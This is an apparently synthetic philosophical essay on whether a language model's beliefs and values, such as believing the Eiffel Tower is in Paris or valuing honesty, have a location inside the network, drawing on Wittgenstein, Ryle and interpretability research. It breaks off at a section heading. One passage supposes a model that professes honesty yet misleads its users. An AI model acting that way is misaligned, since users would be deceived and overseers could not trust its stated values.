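# Do an AI system's beliefs and values have a location?

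## The question and the terms it needs

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by examining its internal workings. Researchers sometimes report finding where in a network a fact, a goal or a character trait is located. Such a claim answers a location question, which has the form "where in this system is its belief that p, or its value V?" Some location questions may have a determinate answer, meaning one that the facts and the meaning of the question settle, whether or not anyone knows it. Others may not, and experiments alone will not show which do.

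A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", plans sensible trips to the tower, and corrects users who put it in Rome. It is natural to say that the model believes the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. It also admits its mistakes and declines to write a false job reference, so it is natural to say that it values honesty. Where in the system are that belief and that value?

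People ask where an AI system's beliefs and values are because they want to check them, change them, or decide whether to trust the system, and one place need not serve all three purposes. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI safety depends on knowing a system's goals and its model of the world, and that a list of its active concepts is not enough, because a system in which *kill* and *humans* are both active could be representing *kill humans* or *don't kill humans*. Someone checking for a goal like *kill humans* needs a place to read it from. Someone who wants to change a belief, for instance to correct an outdated fact, needs a place where an edit changes that belief and leaves the others alone. Deciding whether to trust the system takes more than finding one place where honesty shows up, because something elsewhere in the network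 could work against it.

### Four ways a location question can turn out

Everyday questions about where something is turn out in different ways, and it helps to have plain cases in hand.

1. The question has one answer and nobody knows it. A ring that fell off a boat lies at one spot on the seabed even if no diver ever finds it.
2. The question has an answer once someone makes it precise. The world's tallest mountain is Everest by height above sea level, Mauna Kea in Hawaii by height from base to summit, and Chimborazo in Ecuador by distance of the summit from the Earth's centre. Choose a measure and the dispute is over.
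3. Several answers are equally good. "Which point on the Earth's surface is equally far from both poles?" is already precise, and every point on the equator fits. Someone could add a condition that picks out one point, but that would be a new question.
4. The question is ill-formed. The average Canadian has an income and a number of children, but no address, and no census will turn one up.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes a position called soft instrumentalism, on which beliefs are as real as equators, centres of gravity or the average Canadian. All of these are useful ways of describing a pattern, but are less robustly real than mountains. They differ in whether and how they have a location. A ring's centre of gravity is at an exact point in the empty space in its middle, the equator is a whole line, and the average Canadian lives nowhere in particular.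 So taking beliefs to be abstractions does not settle whether they have locations.

These possibilities may look the same to a researcher who has searched and not found a single place. Neuroscience already has this problem. Mace, in *Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience*, treats uncertainty about which pattern of brain activity carries a memory as a lack of knowledge, which differs from there being no fact to know. She adds that anyone hoping to discover such patterns as they naturally exist must resolve the uncertainty without arbitrary or stipulated boundaries.

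For language models, each of the four outcomes has someone at least sympathetic to it. Chalmers proposes "thought logging", a program that would record an AI system's beliefs and goals over time, and the proposal presumes that there are mostly facts to record. He also thinks that several notions lie close to the word "belief", which he labels belief1, belief2 and so on, and that disputes over which of them is really belief will be at least partly verbal, much like the dispute about the mountains. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that a network has one true division into parts. They would judge a proposed division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, so several divisions could do equally well. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, report the default sceptical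 view that ascribing beliefs or desires to a language model is a category error, a mistake about what kind of thing the model is, in which case there is nothing to locate.

### Attitudes, contents and vehicles

Philosophers class belief as a propositional attitude, a state directed at a proposition, which is roughly what a sentence expresses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the form as "S A that P", where S is the subject, A the attitude and P the proposition. In the Eiffel Tower case, the subject is the model, the attitude is belief, and the proposition is that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. Chalmers points out that a system that believes an earthquake has happened differs greatly from one that has an earthquake as its goal, though both represent an earthquake. So a researcher who finds where a network represents a proposition has not yet located a belief.

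Valuing honesty fits the form less well. A value is a lasting disposition to favour some outcomes or ways of acting over others across many situations, and it is hard to name one proposition that sums up what an honest person favours. It is also easy to confuse a trait with the concept of that trait. Chalmers points out that a system can be sycophantic, habitually flattering and agreeing with users, without having the concept of sycophancy. Conversely, a model summarising a news story about an honest politician presumably uses the concept of honesty, whatever the model itself values.

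A state's content is what it is about, and its vehicle is whatever carries that content. *Empiricism and Vehicles of Thought* (2020) gives the example of a sentence and a map that both represent that Damascus is in Syria. They have the same content but different vehicles. Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, describes a vehicle as a physical state or structure that has causal powers and produces behaviour. Questions about location are about vehicles. The content of the Eiffel Tower belief involves Paris, but that does not tell us where the belief is. Content and vehicle are easier to confuse in technical writing, where, as Williams and colleagues note, "feature" sometimes means a component of the network, such as a neuron, and sometimes a property of the input, such as a curve in a picture.

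The Damascus example also shows that the format of the vehicle can affect whether one fact can be changed separately from others. The printed sentence occupies one line, which an editor can delete without changing the rest of the page. The map represents the same fact with a dot inside a border, but that dot also helps to represent that Damascus lies south of Aleppo and east of Beirut. No patch of ink represents only one of these facts, so moving the dot changes what the map shows about all of them.

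Some beliefs may have no vehicle of their own in any format. A person who believes that there are eight planets also believes that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end, and it is implausible that the mind stores each of these beliefs separately. The usual reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that the mind represents a few beliefs explicitly and can quickly derive the others. The language model that puts the Eiffel Tower in Paris presumably also believes that the tower is not in Oslo. The network need not contain anything that carries the Oslo belief in particular, even if something in it carries the Paris belief.

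Beliefs also differ in whether they are active. A person goes on believing things while thinking of something else, just as salt remains soluble while it sits dry in a jar. The encyclopedia's example is Harry, who thinks that plaid ties are hideous. He has the belief occurrently on the rare occasions when the thought crosses his mind, and dispositionally the rest of the time.

A person's judgment in the moment can differ from how they are disposed to act. Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, discusses a person who sincerely says that the races are intellectually equal, yet often acts and reacts in ways that seem inconsistent with that. A model that wrote, apparently in earnest, that honesty matters above all, and then misled its users, would raise a similar difficulty about values. Finding the activity that produced the model's statement would not be the same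 as finding its disposition.

### Inside a transformer

Most large language models are transformers, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call the standard architecture for building them. A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. It processes the input "The Eiffel Tower is in" as follows.

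The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, thousands of them in a large model. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with two main parts. Attention brings information to a token's position from earlier positions, drawing more from the relevant ones. For example, it can bring what the model has computed at the position of "Tower" to the position of "in". The feed-forward block, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), processes each position separately.

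Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to it, so that a running sum travels up through the layers at every position. Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2025) recommend this picture, the "residual stream", as the better view of a transformer. If $h$ is the vector at one position when it enters a layer, then, leaving out a step that keeps the numbers within a convenient range,

$$h' = h + \text{Attention}(h, \text{earlier positions}), \qquad h'' = h' + \text{MLP}(h'),$$

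and $h''$ goes on to the next layer. After the last layer the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities, and "Paris" should come out on top.

The model's computation uses two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. The weights determine what each attention and feed-forward block does to its input. Training sets them, and in ordinary use they stay the same from one conversation to the next. The activations are the numbers the model computes for a particular input, including every $h$ above. A direction is a vector $d$ in the space of activations. If $d$ has length one, $d \cdot h$ measures how far $h$ points along it, and is calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Researchers use this measurement to estimate how strongly a feature is present, such as the text being about Paris.

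Chalmers suggests that, roughly, a network encodes dispositional attitudes in its weights and occurrent ones in its activations. On this view, the model's belief about the Eiffel Tower is in the weights when the model isn't running, and it appears in the activations when someone asks for directions to the tower.

The mapping is a good first approximation, but beliefs that a model picks up during a conversation do not fit it well. If a user tells a model that a meeting has moved to Thursday, the model can use that information twenty messages later. The belief is inactive in between, which makes it dispositional, but no weight has changed.

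In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how firmly models hold such beliefs. They gave nine models evidence about a coin, then added new tosses and measured how far each model's prediction moved. Equal predictions can differ in firmness. One head in two tosses and twenty heads in forty both suggest a probability of 0.5, but the next toss should shift the first estimate much more. An ideal reasoner would give 64 earlier tosses the same weight as 64 new ones, whether it saw them as a full record or as two totals. Across the nine models, the 64 tosses had the weight of 20 to 53 new ones when the models saw the record, and of 9 to 151 when they saw the totals.

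Li and colleagues conclude that the models store an answer without the evidence for it, and reread the text to determine how firmly to hold it. They tested this further with steering, which adds a vector to the activations to change behaviour and can install an answer that no text supports. In the two smallest models, sixteen new coin tosses undid an answer installed this way, while a neutral passage of the same length left it in place. Coin tosses are a narrow test, and a fact that a model absorbed in training may behave differently. Still, for beliefs formed in conversation, any account of their location should include the text as well as the weights and the activations.

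### The spaces in which "where" can have an answer

To answer "where?", we need a set of places to choose from. For a language model there are at least five such sets, and people switch between them without noticing.

- Data centres. The answer is a building, with the chips that hold the numbers.
- The file of weights. The answer is some set of entries among billions.
- Layers. The answer is a depth in the stack, perhaps with a choice between the attention and the feed-forward block.
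- Token positions. The answer is a place in a text, such as "Tower" as opposed to "in".
- Directions. The answer is a vector in the space of activations at some layer.

Answering the question for one of these spaces may not answer it for another. Suppose a company runs the same model from three data centres. An engineer asked which building holds the belief about the Eiffel Tower could name any of the three with equal justification. But the three copies of the file are identical, so if some set of entries carries the belief, it is the same set in each copy.

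Between conversations there are no tokens, so the standing belief has no token position, and it makes no sense to ask for one. Once someone types a prompt, it makes sense to ask for the token position of the activity that follows. Chalmers describes an experiment using a method called causal tracing, in which Meng and colleagues corrupted a model's processing of "The Eiffel Tower" and then restored activations piece by piece to see which of them brought "Paris" back. Apart from the last layer, just before the output, activations in a certain middle layer mattered most. At most, this result identifies a layer for a particular prompt, without identifying entries in the file.

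The difference between directions and single units (the individual entries of the vector) is less obvious and takes a little arithmetic to explain. According to Williams and colleagues, many researchers now suppose that a network encodes its features as directions across many neurons. In a toy model with only two units, the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ might stand for "this text is about Paris" and $(0.8, -0.6)$ for "this text is in French". An English text about Paris might then produce the activations $(3, 4)$, and a French text about cheese might produce $(4, -3)$.

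Both units are active in both cases, and neither is specific to Paris or to French. Along the Paris direction, however, the first text scores $0.6 \times 3 + 0.8 \times 4 = 5$ and the second scores $0.6 \times 4 - 0.8 \times 3 = 0$. Neither unit carries the information about Paris by itself, but two numbers are enough to specify a direction that does.

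## What grammar shows about asking where a belief is

"The belief is in layer 16" has the same construction as "the file is in the folder", but the two sentences may not work in the same way. Anyone who understands the sentence about the file knows that they can open the folder, look for the file, move it elsewhere and count what remains. It is less obvious what to do with the sentence about the belief. Several twentieth-century philosophers argued that comparable sentences about human minds only resemble claims about where something is. Others thought the argument proved much less than it seemed to.

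### Surface grammar and depth grammar

The argument owes most to the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. In section 664 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he distinguishes a word's surface grammar from its depth grammar. Surface grammar is how the word fits into a sentence, and we notice it first because we can hear it. Depth grammar is how people use the word, including which questions about it make sense and what would count as an answer.

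Wittgenstein's example is the verb "to mean". "I meant him" has the same form as "I kicked him", which reports an act with a beginning and an end. So we look for an act of meaning, and Wittgenstein asks when it began and what course it took. A teacher who shows a pupil how to continue a number series means the pupil to write a particular number at the hundredth place, though the teacher may never have thought of that number. Wittgenstein concludes that it is badly misleading to call meaning a mental activity. He adds that one could also call a rise in the price of butter an activity of the butter, which is harmless if it causes no problems.

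*Depth Grammar and Surface Grammar of Religious Belief* points out that Wittgenstein never fully defines the two terms. But his practice suggests a procedure, which is to find the ordinary sentence that a puzzling one resembles and check which of the questions that suit the ordinary sentence still make sense for the puzzling one.

The terms are easy to confuse with "surface structure" and "deep structure", which Noam Chomsky made famous in the linguistics of the 1960s. Chomsky's deep structure is a level of syntax that linguists posit behind the words. "John is eager to please" and "John is easy to please" sound alike, but John does the pleasing in the first and is pleased in the second, and the theory explains this by deriving them from different underlying structures. Wittgenstein's depth grammar, by contrast, is what people do with a word over many occasions, which anyone can observe.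 The sentences about the file and the belief presumably have the same syntax at every level, but their depth grammars could still be very different.

A file can be "in" a folder without the folder being a container. The file's data may be scattered across a disk, and "in the folder" means only that the folder's listing has an entry for the file. So the trouble with "the belief is in layer 16" is that understanding the sentence doesn't tell us how to answer the follow-up questions, not that a layer isn't a container. Could someone move the belief from layer 16 to layer 20? How many beliefs does the layer hold, and is the belief that the tower is not in Oslo one of them? An engineer might find a good way to answer some of these questions.

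People often say "the value is in the weights" to contrast training with the written instructions that a company places at the start of each conversation. In this sense, the claim can be tested by deleting the instructions and seeing whether the model still declines to write the false job reference. The claim is then about where the model's honesty comes from, and it may well be true. But it doesn't follow that some of the weights are the honest ones. "Which weights?" is a different question, and the grammar of "in the weights" makes the change hard to notice.

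Time raises a similar difficulty. Wittgenstein observes that "For a second he felt violent pain" sounds normal, while "For a second he felt deep grief" sounds odd, because "grief" describes a pattern that recurs with variations over a life. Values are like grief. A model's activations at one layer exist for a tiny fraction of a second, and "valuing honesty" is a strange name for what they do in that time. A researcher could still say that the activations express the value or result from it.

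### Wittgenstein on the place of thinking

In the *Blue Book*, notes he dictated to students in 1933–34, Wittgenstein describes thinking as essentially operating with signs. We do this with the hand when we think by writing, and with the mouth and larynx when we think by speaking. He concludes that if we want to name a place where thinking happens, we can reasonably name the paper we write on or the mouth we speak with.

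Wittgenstein doesn't object to people saying that they think in their heads, but he asks why the head seems a so much better answer than the alternatives. He traces this to an analogy between "thinking" and "writing" that we try to apply in every respect. Because "thinking" is a verb like "writing", we look for a separate activity that it names. An English sentence and a French one can express the same thought, so we conclude that the thought is neither sentence. Since the sentences are somewhere, we conclude that the thought must be somewhere too. He compares this to looking for the place of the king that the rules of chess mention, rather than the places of the wooden kings in the various sets.

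A language model can write in English that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, name the same city in French, and plot the tower correctly on a map. These outputs may well share a source further back in the model, and an experiment could look for one. But we have no reason to think there is one just because the belief is none of the outputs. It is easy to make the same mistake here and assume that, since the outputs appear in definite places, the belief must be in a place further back.

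Wittgenstein says that certainly does not make it nonsense to talk about where a thought takes place. He writes, "This phrase has sense, if we give it sense," and then describes two ways of doing so.

In one of Wittgenstein's examples, a man watches his own brain in a mirror while he thinks. He observes a correlation between the train of words and images that he calls his thought and the sight of his brain at work. Wittgenstein says that we could correctly call both expressions of thought, and that we had better reject the question "where is the thought itself?" to prevent confusion. If the man still says that the thought takes place in his head, he means the kind of observation he has just made.

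In the other example, people look at some objects in a room while someone pushes a thin instrument into their brains. Whenever the tip reaches a particular point, a particular small part of the visual field disappears, so the experimenter can match points in the brain to points in the visual field. A person asked where they see the image of a book could then mention the objects beside it, name a part of the visual field, or say "three inches behind my left eye". Before the experiment, nobody would have known what the last answer meant.

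This is close to what interpretability researchers do when they disable or restore parts of a network and record which answers change. By Wittgenstein's standard, such an experiment can give "the belief is in layer 16" a sense, but only as much as the experiment supports. If disturbing layer 16 changes the answer "Paris", we can use the sentence to report that. Whether layer 15 also holds some of the belief, or whether the belief could move, remains unsettled until someone says how to find out.

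Wittgenstein contrasts these cases with a man who claims to feel his visual image two inches behind the bridge of his nose, and with a water diviner who says he feels in his hands that the water is some feet under the ground. We know what "three feet under the ground" means when people dig or measure. The diviner uses the phrase without explaining how his feeling connects with digging or measuring. A claim about a belief's location is incomplete in the same way if it comes with no test.

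### Must a trace have been left?

Wittgenstein's later remarks are more radical. In sections 605 to 610 of *Zettel*, a posthumous collection, he begins by saying that one of the most dangerous ideas in philosophy is, oddly enough, that we think with our heads or in them. He says that picturing thought as a process in a completely enclosed space makes it seem occult. He also asks whether thinking is a kind of digestion that the mind performs and, if so, whether an inorganic process could replace it, as an artificial limb replaces a leg.

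In a passage that has puzzled readers, Wittgenstein writes that nothing seems more natural to him than to suppose that no process in the brain correlates with thinking, so that nobody could read a person's thoughts from their brain. He assumes that impulses go out from the brain when he speaks or writes, but he asks why the order in them should continue further inwards instead of arising out of chaos. He compares this to certain plants, in the passage that opens McDonough's (2004) *Wittgenstein, German Organicism, Chaos, and the Center of Life*. A seed of these plants always produces the kind of plant it came from, yet nothing in the seed corresponds to that plant. To know what will grow, one would have to know the seed's history.

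Wittgenstein applies this to memory. He describes seeing a man he met years ago, recognising him and remembering his name, and asks why something must have stayed in his nervous system all that time, in whatever form, to cause the remembering. If the possibility that nothing did upsets our concept of causality, he says, it is high time it was upset.

For a language model, that question has a good answer. Training can influence what the model does later only through the weights. A copy of the weights on a new machine will complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" just as the original does, although that machine had no part in the training. Two models with the same architecture and weights compute the same probabilities for the same text, apart from small rounding differences, however they were trained. Language models are therefore unlike Wittgenstein's seeds, which are identical but grow into different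 plants depending on their origin, and something about the weights must account for "Paris".

One can still make the more modest claim that remembering depends on the brain, but that the brain need not hold a copy of each memory. Moyal-Sharrock (2009) argues in *Wittgenstein and the Memory Debate* that this was Wittgenstein's view. She quotes an example from his lectures in which hearing *God Save the King* changes an area of a person's brain, and destroying that area prevents the person from remembering the occasion. Wittgenstein says this would be no reason to think that the structure there represents *God Save the King* better than *Rule Britannia*.

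She sometimes goes further and says that no physiological connection links her trip to Cambodia with her recollections of it. That is hard to believe, given what brain damage can do to memory, but the remark about the anthem doesn't depend on this claim.

Section 612 of *Zettel* describes a more detailed case, in which someone makes marks on paper while listening to a text read aloud. Later he recites the text while running his eyes along the marks. He can't do it without the paper, and if someone alters or tears part of it, he falters or gets stuck. Yet the marks are not writing, and no rules connect them with the words. Wittgenstein thinks the text is not laid down in the marks, and he asks why it should be laid down in our nervous system.

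So tampering with the marks spoils the recital, even though nobody could read the text from them. Researchers get the same kind of evidence by interfering with a network, and the same may be true of layer 16. Showing that the model can't produce "Paris" without the layer doesn't show that the layer carries the information in a form that follows some rule, which takes further work to establish. The example shows only that such a rule may be missing. When researchers do find one, such as a direction whose score tracks whether a text is about Paris, the comparison with the meaningless marks no longer holds for that case.

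### Ryle's visitor

Gilbert Ryle, an Oxford philosopher, had a different way of catching misplaced questions. *Descartes' Myth*, the first chapter of *The Concept of Mind* (Ryle, 1949), describes a foreigner visiting Oxford or Cambridge for the first time. His hosts show him colleges, libraries, playing fields, museums and offices, and he asks where the university is. They have to explain that the university is the way all of these are organised, not another institution beside them. He has made a category mistake by putting the university in the same logical type as its colleges.

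Ryle attacked the view, which he traced to Descartes, that a mind is a non-physical thing inside the body, with its own hidden workings. His examples are useful here because they differ in how location applies to them, a difference he does not stress.

A child at a parade watches the battalions, batteries and squadrons go by and asks when the division will appear. The division has been passing all along, because it is wherever its units are. Oxford University has a location too, in Oxford. It makes sense to ask where the division and the university are, and the mistake is to expect to find something in addition to their parts. The Average Taxpayer, like the average Canadian, has no location. Because John Doe thinks of the Average Taxpayer as a fellow citizen, he comes to imagine an elusive man who is "everywhere yet nowhere".

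Ryle imagines a newcomer to cricket who sees who bowls, who bats and who keeps wicket, and then asks whose job it is to supply the team spirit. He answers that team spirit is not an additional job but roughly the keenness with which the players do all these jobs.

The belief about the Eiffel Tower could be like the division. If a definite set of weights is jointly responsible for it, the belief is where those weights are, and a researcher who has described them all should not go on to look for the belief as well. Honesty looks more like team spirit. A model shows it in how it answers, summarises, and admits mistakes, and asking "which layer does the honesty?" sounds much like the newcomer's question about cricket. Still, team spirit can have local causes. A side may lose it when the captain goes off injured, which is useful for a coach to know, but nobody would say that the captain is the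 team spirit. In the same way, if changing one part of a network makes a model less honest, that part matters to its honesty, perhaps a great deal, without being the place where the honesty is.

Ryle also tests whether two terms belong to the same category by checking whether we can join them with "and". A shopper may say that she bought a left glove and a right glove, but it would be absurd to add that she also bought a pair. Ryle's other example is a joke about a woman who comes home "in a flood of tears and a sedan-chair", which makes no more sense with "or".

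"The folder contains a letter, a photograph and a spreadsheet" sounds natural. "Layer 16 contains an attention block, a feed-forward block and the belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris" sounds wrong, and "the model consists of attention weights, feed-forward weights and honesty" sounds worse. This would show that beliefs and values have no location if the test were a reliable way to detect things without one.

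An odd-sounding conjunction doesn't show that either thing it lists lacks a location. "This disk contains magnetised regions and a photograph of my aunt" sounds odd, but the photograph is on the disk, at an address the computer can look up. The oddness comes from counting the same thing twice or from switching levels of description. Ryle warns that his argument does not make either half of such a conjunction absurd on its own. He does not deny that there are mental processes, and gives long division as an example. So someone can correctly say that a model has a belief and that layer 16 performs a certain computation, but would be wrong to list the belief among the model's components.

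### Ascribing to a part what belongs to the whole

The neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker, a leading Wittgenstein scholar, applied this style of argument to brain science in *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003). They object when scientists write that the brain, or some region of it, believes, decides or remembers. They say only the whole creature does these things, and they call ascribing them to a part of it the mereological fallacy, after mereology, the study of parts and wholes. Moyal-Sharrock traces the idea to Aristotle, who held that saying the soul is angry is as inexact as saying it weaves webs or builds houses. She also quotes the remark by Wittgenstein that the modern version draws on, that we can say only of a human being, and what behaves like one, that it sees, is blind, or is conscious.

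Daniel Dennett and John Searle replied in a debate published as *Neuroscience and Philosophy* (2007). Dennett agreed that persons differ from their parts, a distinction he had drawn himself decades before. But he thought that science explains a clever system by dividing it into less clever parts, which do something like believing or deciding in a reduced form, and then dividing those parts again until nothing clever is left. He also doubted that the rule existed. People already say that chess computers want to protect a queen, and he thought Bennett and Hacker needed evidence about how people actually speak to claim that such talk breaks the rules of the language.

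Searle objected that they confuse the grounds for ascribing a state with the state itself. We can tell that someone is in pain from how they behave, but the pain isn't the behaviour. He held that conscious thoughts and feelings are real events that occur in brains.

Dennett's reply is the stronger one for language models because it doesn't require settling anything about consciousness. Its drawback is that if layer 16 only does something *like* believing, finding that process there does not yet show where the model's belief is.

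Bennett and Hacker's charge also applies only to sentences that ascribe a belief to a part, such as "Layer 16 believes that the tower is in Paris." "The model's belief is in layer 16" ascribes the belief to the model and then gives it a place, so someone could accept everything Bennett and Hacker say about parts and wholes and still ask where the belief is. A doctor can likewise say what the inner ear contributes to balance, even though the person, not the ear, keeps her balance.

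Bennett and Hacker have a separate argument against the idea that beliefs have a location. To remember something, they say, is to retain an ability, and one can retain an ability without storing it anywhere. Only the neural structures that make the ability possible persist in the brain. They allow that people can store information, for example by writing it down and filing the paper in a cabinet, or by entering it in a computer, which then contains it.

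A language model doesn't fit neatly on either side of this contrast. It runs on a computer, and its weights are in a file. If that file were a list of sentences that included "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris", it would store the fact exactly as the filing cabinet does. But no one wrote that sentence into the weights. Training adjusted the numbers until the model could give the answer, which sounds more like acquiring an ability. The weights resemble the filing cabinet in being a readable file, but they resemble the brain in how they came to be useful. It is therefore too quick to conclude that the model stores facts because it is a computer program, or that there is nothing to find because abilities aren't stored.

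### Could a thought be in the skull?

The most sustained debate about where thoughts are took place around 1960, over the identity theory. In *Sensations and Brain Processes* (1959), J. J. C. Smart proposed that having a sensation is a process in the brain, much as lightning is an electrical discharge. He said that "sensation" and "brain process" differ in meaning but refer to the same thing.

1. If a thought is a brain process, then whatever is true of the one is true of the other.
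2. The brain process has a place in the skull.
3. It makes no sense to say that a thought has a place in the skull.
4. So the thought is not the brain process.

Jerome Shaffer stated the third step in *Could Mental States Be Brain Processes?* (1961), where he argued that if someone reports a sudden thought, it makes no more sense to ask where in the body it occurred than to ask whether it was cubical. Norman Malcolm, a student and friend of Wittgenstein, made the same objection in *Scientific Materialism and the Identity Theory* (1964). He added that a thought needs surroundings, while a brain process, described as a brain process, does not. For example, nobody could think that the king is in check if chess did not exist.

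Smart had already answered that two expressions can follow different rules and still refer to one thing. "Somebody" and "the doctor" behave differently in sentences, but if somebody telephoned and it was the doctor, there was only one caller. The same may be true of "experience" and "brain process". If it is, we can easily adopt a convention that lets us speak of experiences in the terms we use for physical processes, which would add to the present rules without changing any of them. Shaffer also allowed that people could adopt a rule that locates a mental event wherever the corresponding brain process is.

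The two sides therefore disagreed less than the quarrel suggests. Wittgenstein had said much the same in the *Blue Book*, that the phrase has sense if we give it sense. The third step should read "it makes no sense *so far*", and the conclusion does not follow from that.

The convention has two limits. First, if a rule places each thought wherever its brain process is, finding the thought there is no further evidence that the two are identical, because the rule guarantees it. Second, the rule works only if there is one process to follow. Suppose one team places a model's belief at the layer whose disruption does most to prevent the answer "Paris", and another places it at the earliest layer from which the answer can be read. Both rules are reasonable, but they could pick out different layers for the same model and prompt. A convention can make the question precise, just as choosing a measure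 makes a mountain's height precise, but nothing about the network determines which convention to adopt.

Thomas Nagel suggested in *Physicalism* (1965) that we can avoid the objection without a new convention by comparing a person's *having* a thought with her body's *being* in a certain physical state. Both happen wherever the person is. If she has the thought in the kitchen, her body is in that state in the kitchen.

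Nagel's answer also applies to models, but it tells us little. The model's believing that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris takes place wherever the model runs, which could be any of several data centres. This fits ordinary usage but doesn't help someone who wants to edit the belief. Malcolm's point about surroundings is more serious. If a state is the belief that the tower is in Paris partly because of its connections with Paris and with how people use the word, then a full description of layer 16 will leave out part of what makes the state that belief. It might still describe the vehicle, the thing that carries the content, just as a banknote is in a wallet although its being money depends on a good deal outside the wallet.

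### Can present usage forbid a discovery?

Malcolm had made a bolder claim in his book *Dreaming* (1959). He argued that we learn to speak of dreams from people who wake up and tell them, so the waking report settles whether someone dreamt. In his view, if physiologists instead use eye movements during sleep to measure how long a dream lasted, they have started using the word "dream" for something else rather than discovered something about dreams.

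Hilary Putnam replied in *Dreaming and "Depth Grammar"* (1962). Scientists often find better tests for something that people already talk about, and he saw no good reason to count each new test as a change of meaning. For example, doctors may know an illness for centuries by its fever and rash, and then find the microbe that causes it. They can then say that one patient with the rash never had the illness, and that another had it without the rash. Both statements would have sounded contradictory to anyone who thought the symptoms defined the disease. It is more natural to say that the doctors learned something about the same illness.

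In *Operationalism and Ordinary Language* (1965), Charles Chihara and Jerry Fodor asked how we connect behaviour with mental states. They compared this with how physicists infer from a thin streak of fog in a cloud chamber that a charged particle has passed. The inference is good because a whole theory, with particles in it, explains what the physicists see. It doesn't depend on a rule of language linking streaks to particles, or on anyone having observed particles some other way and counted how often streaks accompany them. Chihara and Fodor thought our talk of pains, dreams and beliefs works similarly. We learn many connections at once, and we ascribe a state to a person because it explains what they do.

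If that is right, a belief is something we infer to explain behaviour, and it is sensible to look inside the system for whatever explains it. Putnam, Chihara and Fodor have the stronger argument on whether present usage can forbid a discovery. Wittgenstein need not have disagreed with them as much as Malcolm did. Hutchinson and Read's *Grammar* quotes his lecture remark that "there is no such thing as a completed grammar", and if the grammar of "belief" is incomplete, people can extend it to include talk of beliefs in an AI system's layers.

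The extended use must stay connected to the old one, though. If the microbe had been as common in healthy people as in sick ones, finding it would have taught the doctors nothing about the disease. In the Eiffel Tower case, the old use covers answering questions, planning trips, correcting people who say Rome, and concluding that the tower isn't in Oslo. Suppose researchers alter layer 16 and the model now completes the sentence with "Rome" but still plans visits to the tower from hotels in Paris. They have found something that controls one sentence. If they called it the location of the belief, Malcolm's accusation against the physiologists would be fair here.

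Even so, no discovery could give the Average Taxpayer an address. We can't tell from the word "in" whether "belief" works more like the name of a disease or more like "the Average Taxpayer". That depends on what a belief is, and Ryle, who took believing to be largely a matter of dispositions, would have answered differently from Fodor.

### Shanahan on talking about language models

All of these arguments grant that someone has the belief, and dispute whether it has a location. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher who draws on Wittgenstein, raised a more basic doubt about whether "believes" is the right word for a language model.

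Shanahan starts from the fact that a language model computes probabilities for the next token. A person who types "The Eiffel Tower is in" wants to know where the tower is. On his analysis, the person has actually asked the model which words are likely to come next, given the way people write. "Paris" correctly answers that question, and the reader takes it as an answer to the question about the tower.

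Shanahan accepts casual usage, such as saying that a watch doesn't realise the clocks have changed, which nobody misunderstands. But he warns that when a system is fluent, we are tempted to use "knows" and "believes" with everything they imply about people. He argues that belief, in the full sense, requires the ability to tell truth from falsehood and to revise one's view in light of evidence from the world we share. The bare model, which only continues sequences, lacks this ability. A larger system that connects the model to cameras or a search engine may come closer.

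If he is right, the question "where is the bare model's belief about the Eiffel Tower?" wrongly assumes that the bare model has such a belief. A researcher could still reasonably ask where the network encodes the association between "Eiffel Tower" and "Paris", and much of what interpretability experiments measure could answer that question.

His critics think he is too quick to infer what a model is from how engineers train it. In *LLMs Are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024), Stephen Downes, Patrick Forber and Alex Grzankowski accept that engineers build and train these systems to predict tokens, but deny that this explains everything the systems can do. They compare it to explaining all of evolution and development from the point of view of the gene. Organisms do pass on genes, but this leaves out much of what a biologist wants to know about how an organism grows and behaves. Similarly,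 a network that predicts text about towers and cities well may do so using something that deserves to be called a belief. Saying that it only predicts the next token doesn't rule this out, just as saying that a crow only passes on its genes doesn't rule out the crow having beliefs.

Shanahan has since said that readers mistook his purpose. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he rejects the reductionist reading and presents the original paper as part of a project about the use and misuse of words. He also recalls proposing with others that we can use human terms fairly freely if we frame what a model does as role play. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) goes further than the original paper by calling present-day models "surely more than" stochastic parrots, a label for systems that stitch together language without regard to meaning. *Simulacra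 as Conscious Exotica* (2024) draws on Wittgenstein to consider whether it could ever make sense to call such systems conscious. His position is therefore less of a prohibition than it first seemed. He holds that our words for minds developed among humans and other animals, and that we have to work out case by case how they apply to something new.

His condition about evidence has also become easier to meet. Models now routinely search the web and run code, and change their answers according to the results. The system that revises its view is then the running model together with the text it is processing and its search engine or other tools. If this larger system believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, searching only the file of weights may miss part of what has the belief.

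## Which system has the belief and where that system ends

To look for a belief inside a system, we need to know which system has it. "The AI" could mean a file of weights, a program running on particular chips, one conversation, or the helpful character that a user seems to be talking to. Any of these could have the belief, and they need not all believe the same things.

Suppose Ana and Ben are planning trips to Paris in separate conversations with the same model. Ana pastes in a notice that a strike has closed the Eiffel Tower all week, and the model moves her visit to the following week. Ben pastes in a notice that the unions have called off the strike, and the model suggests he go up the tower tomorrow. If they ask at the same moment whether the tower is open, the model tells Ana no and Ben yes. Both conversations run on the same weights. Does the system believe the tower is open?

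### The weights and the chips

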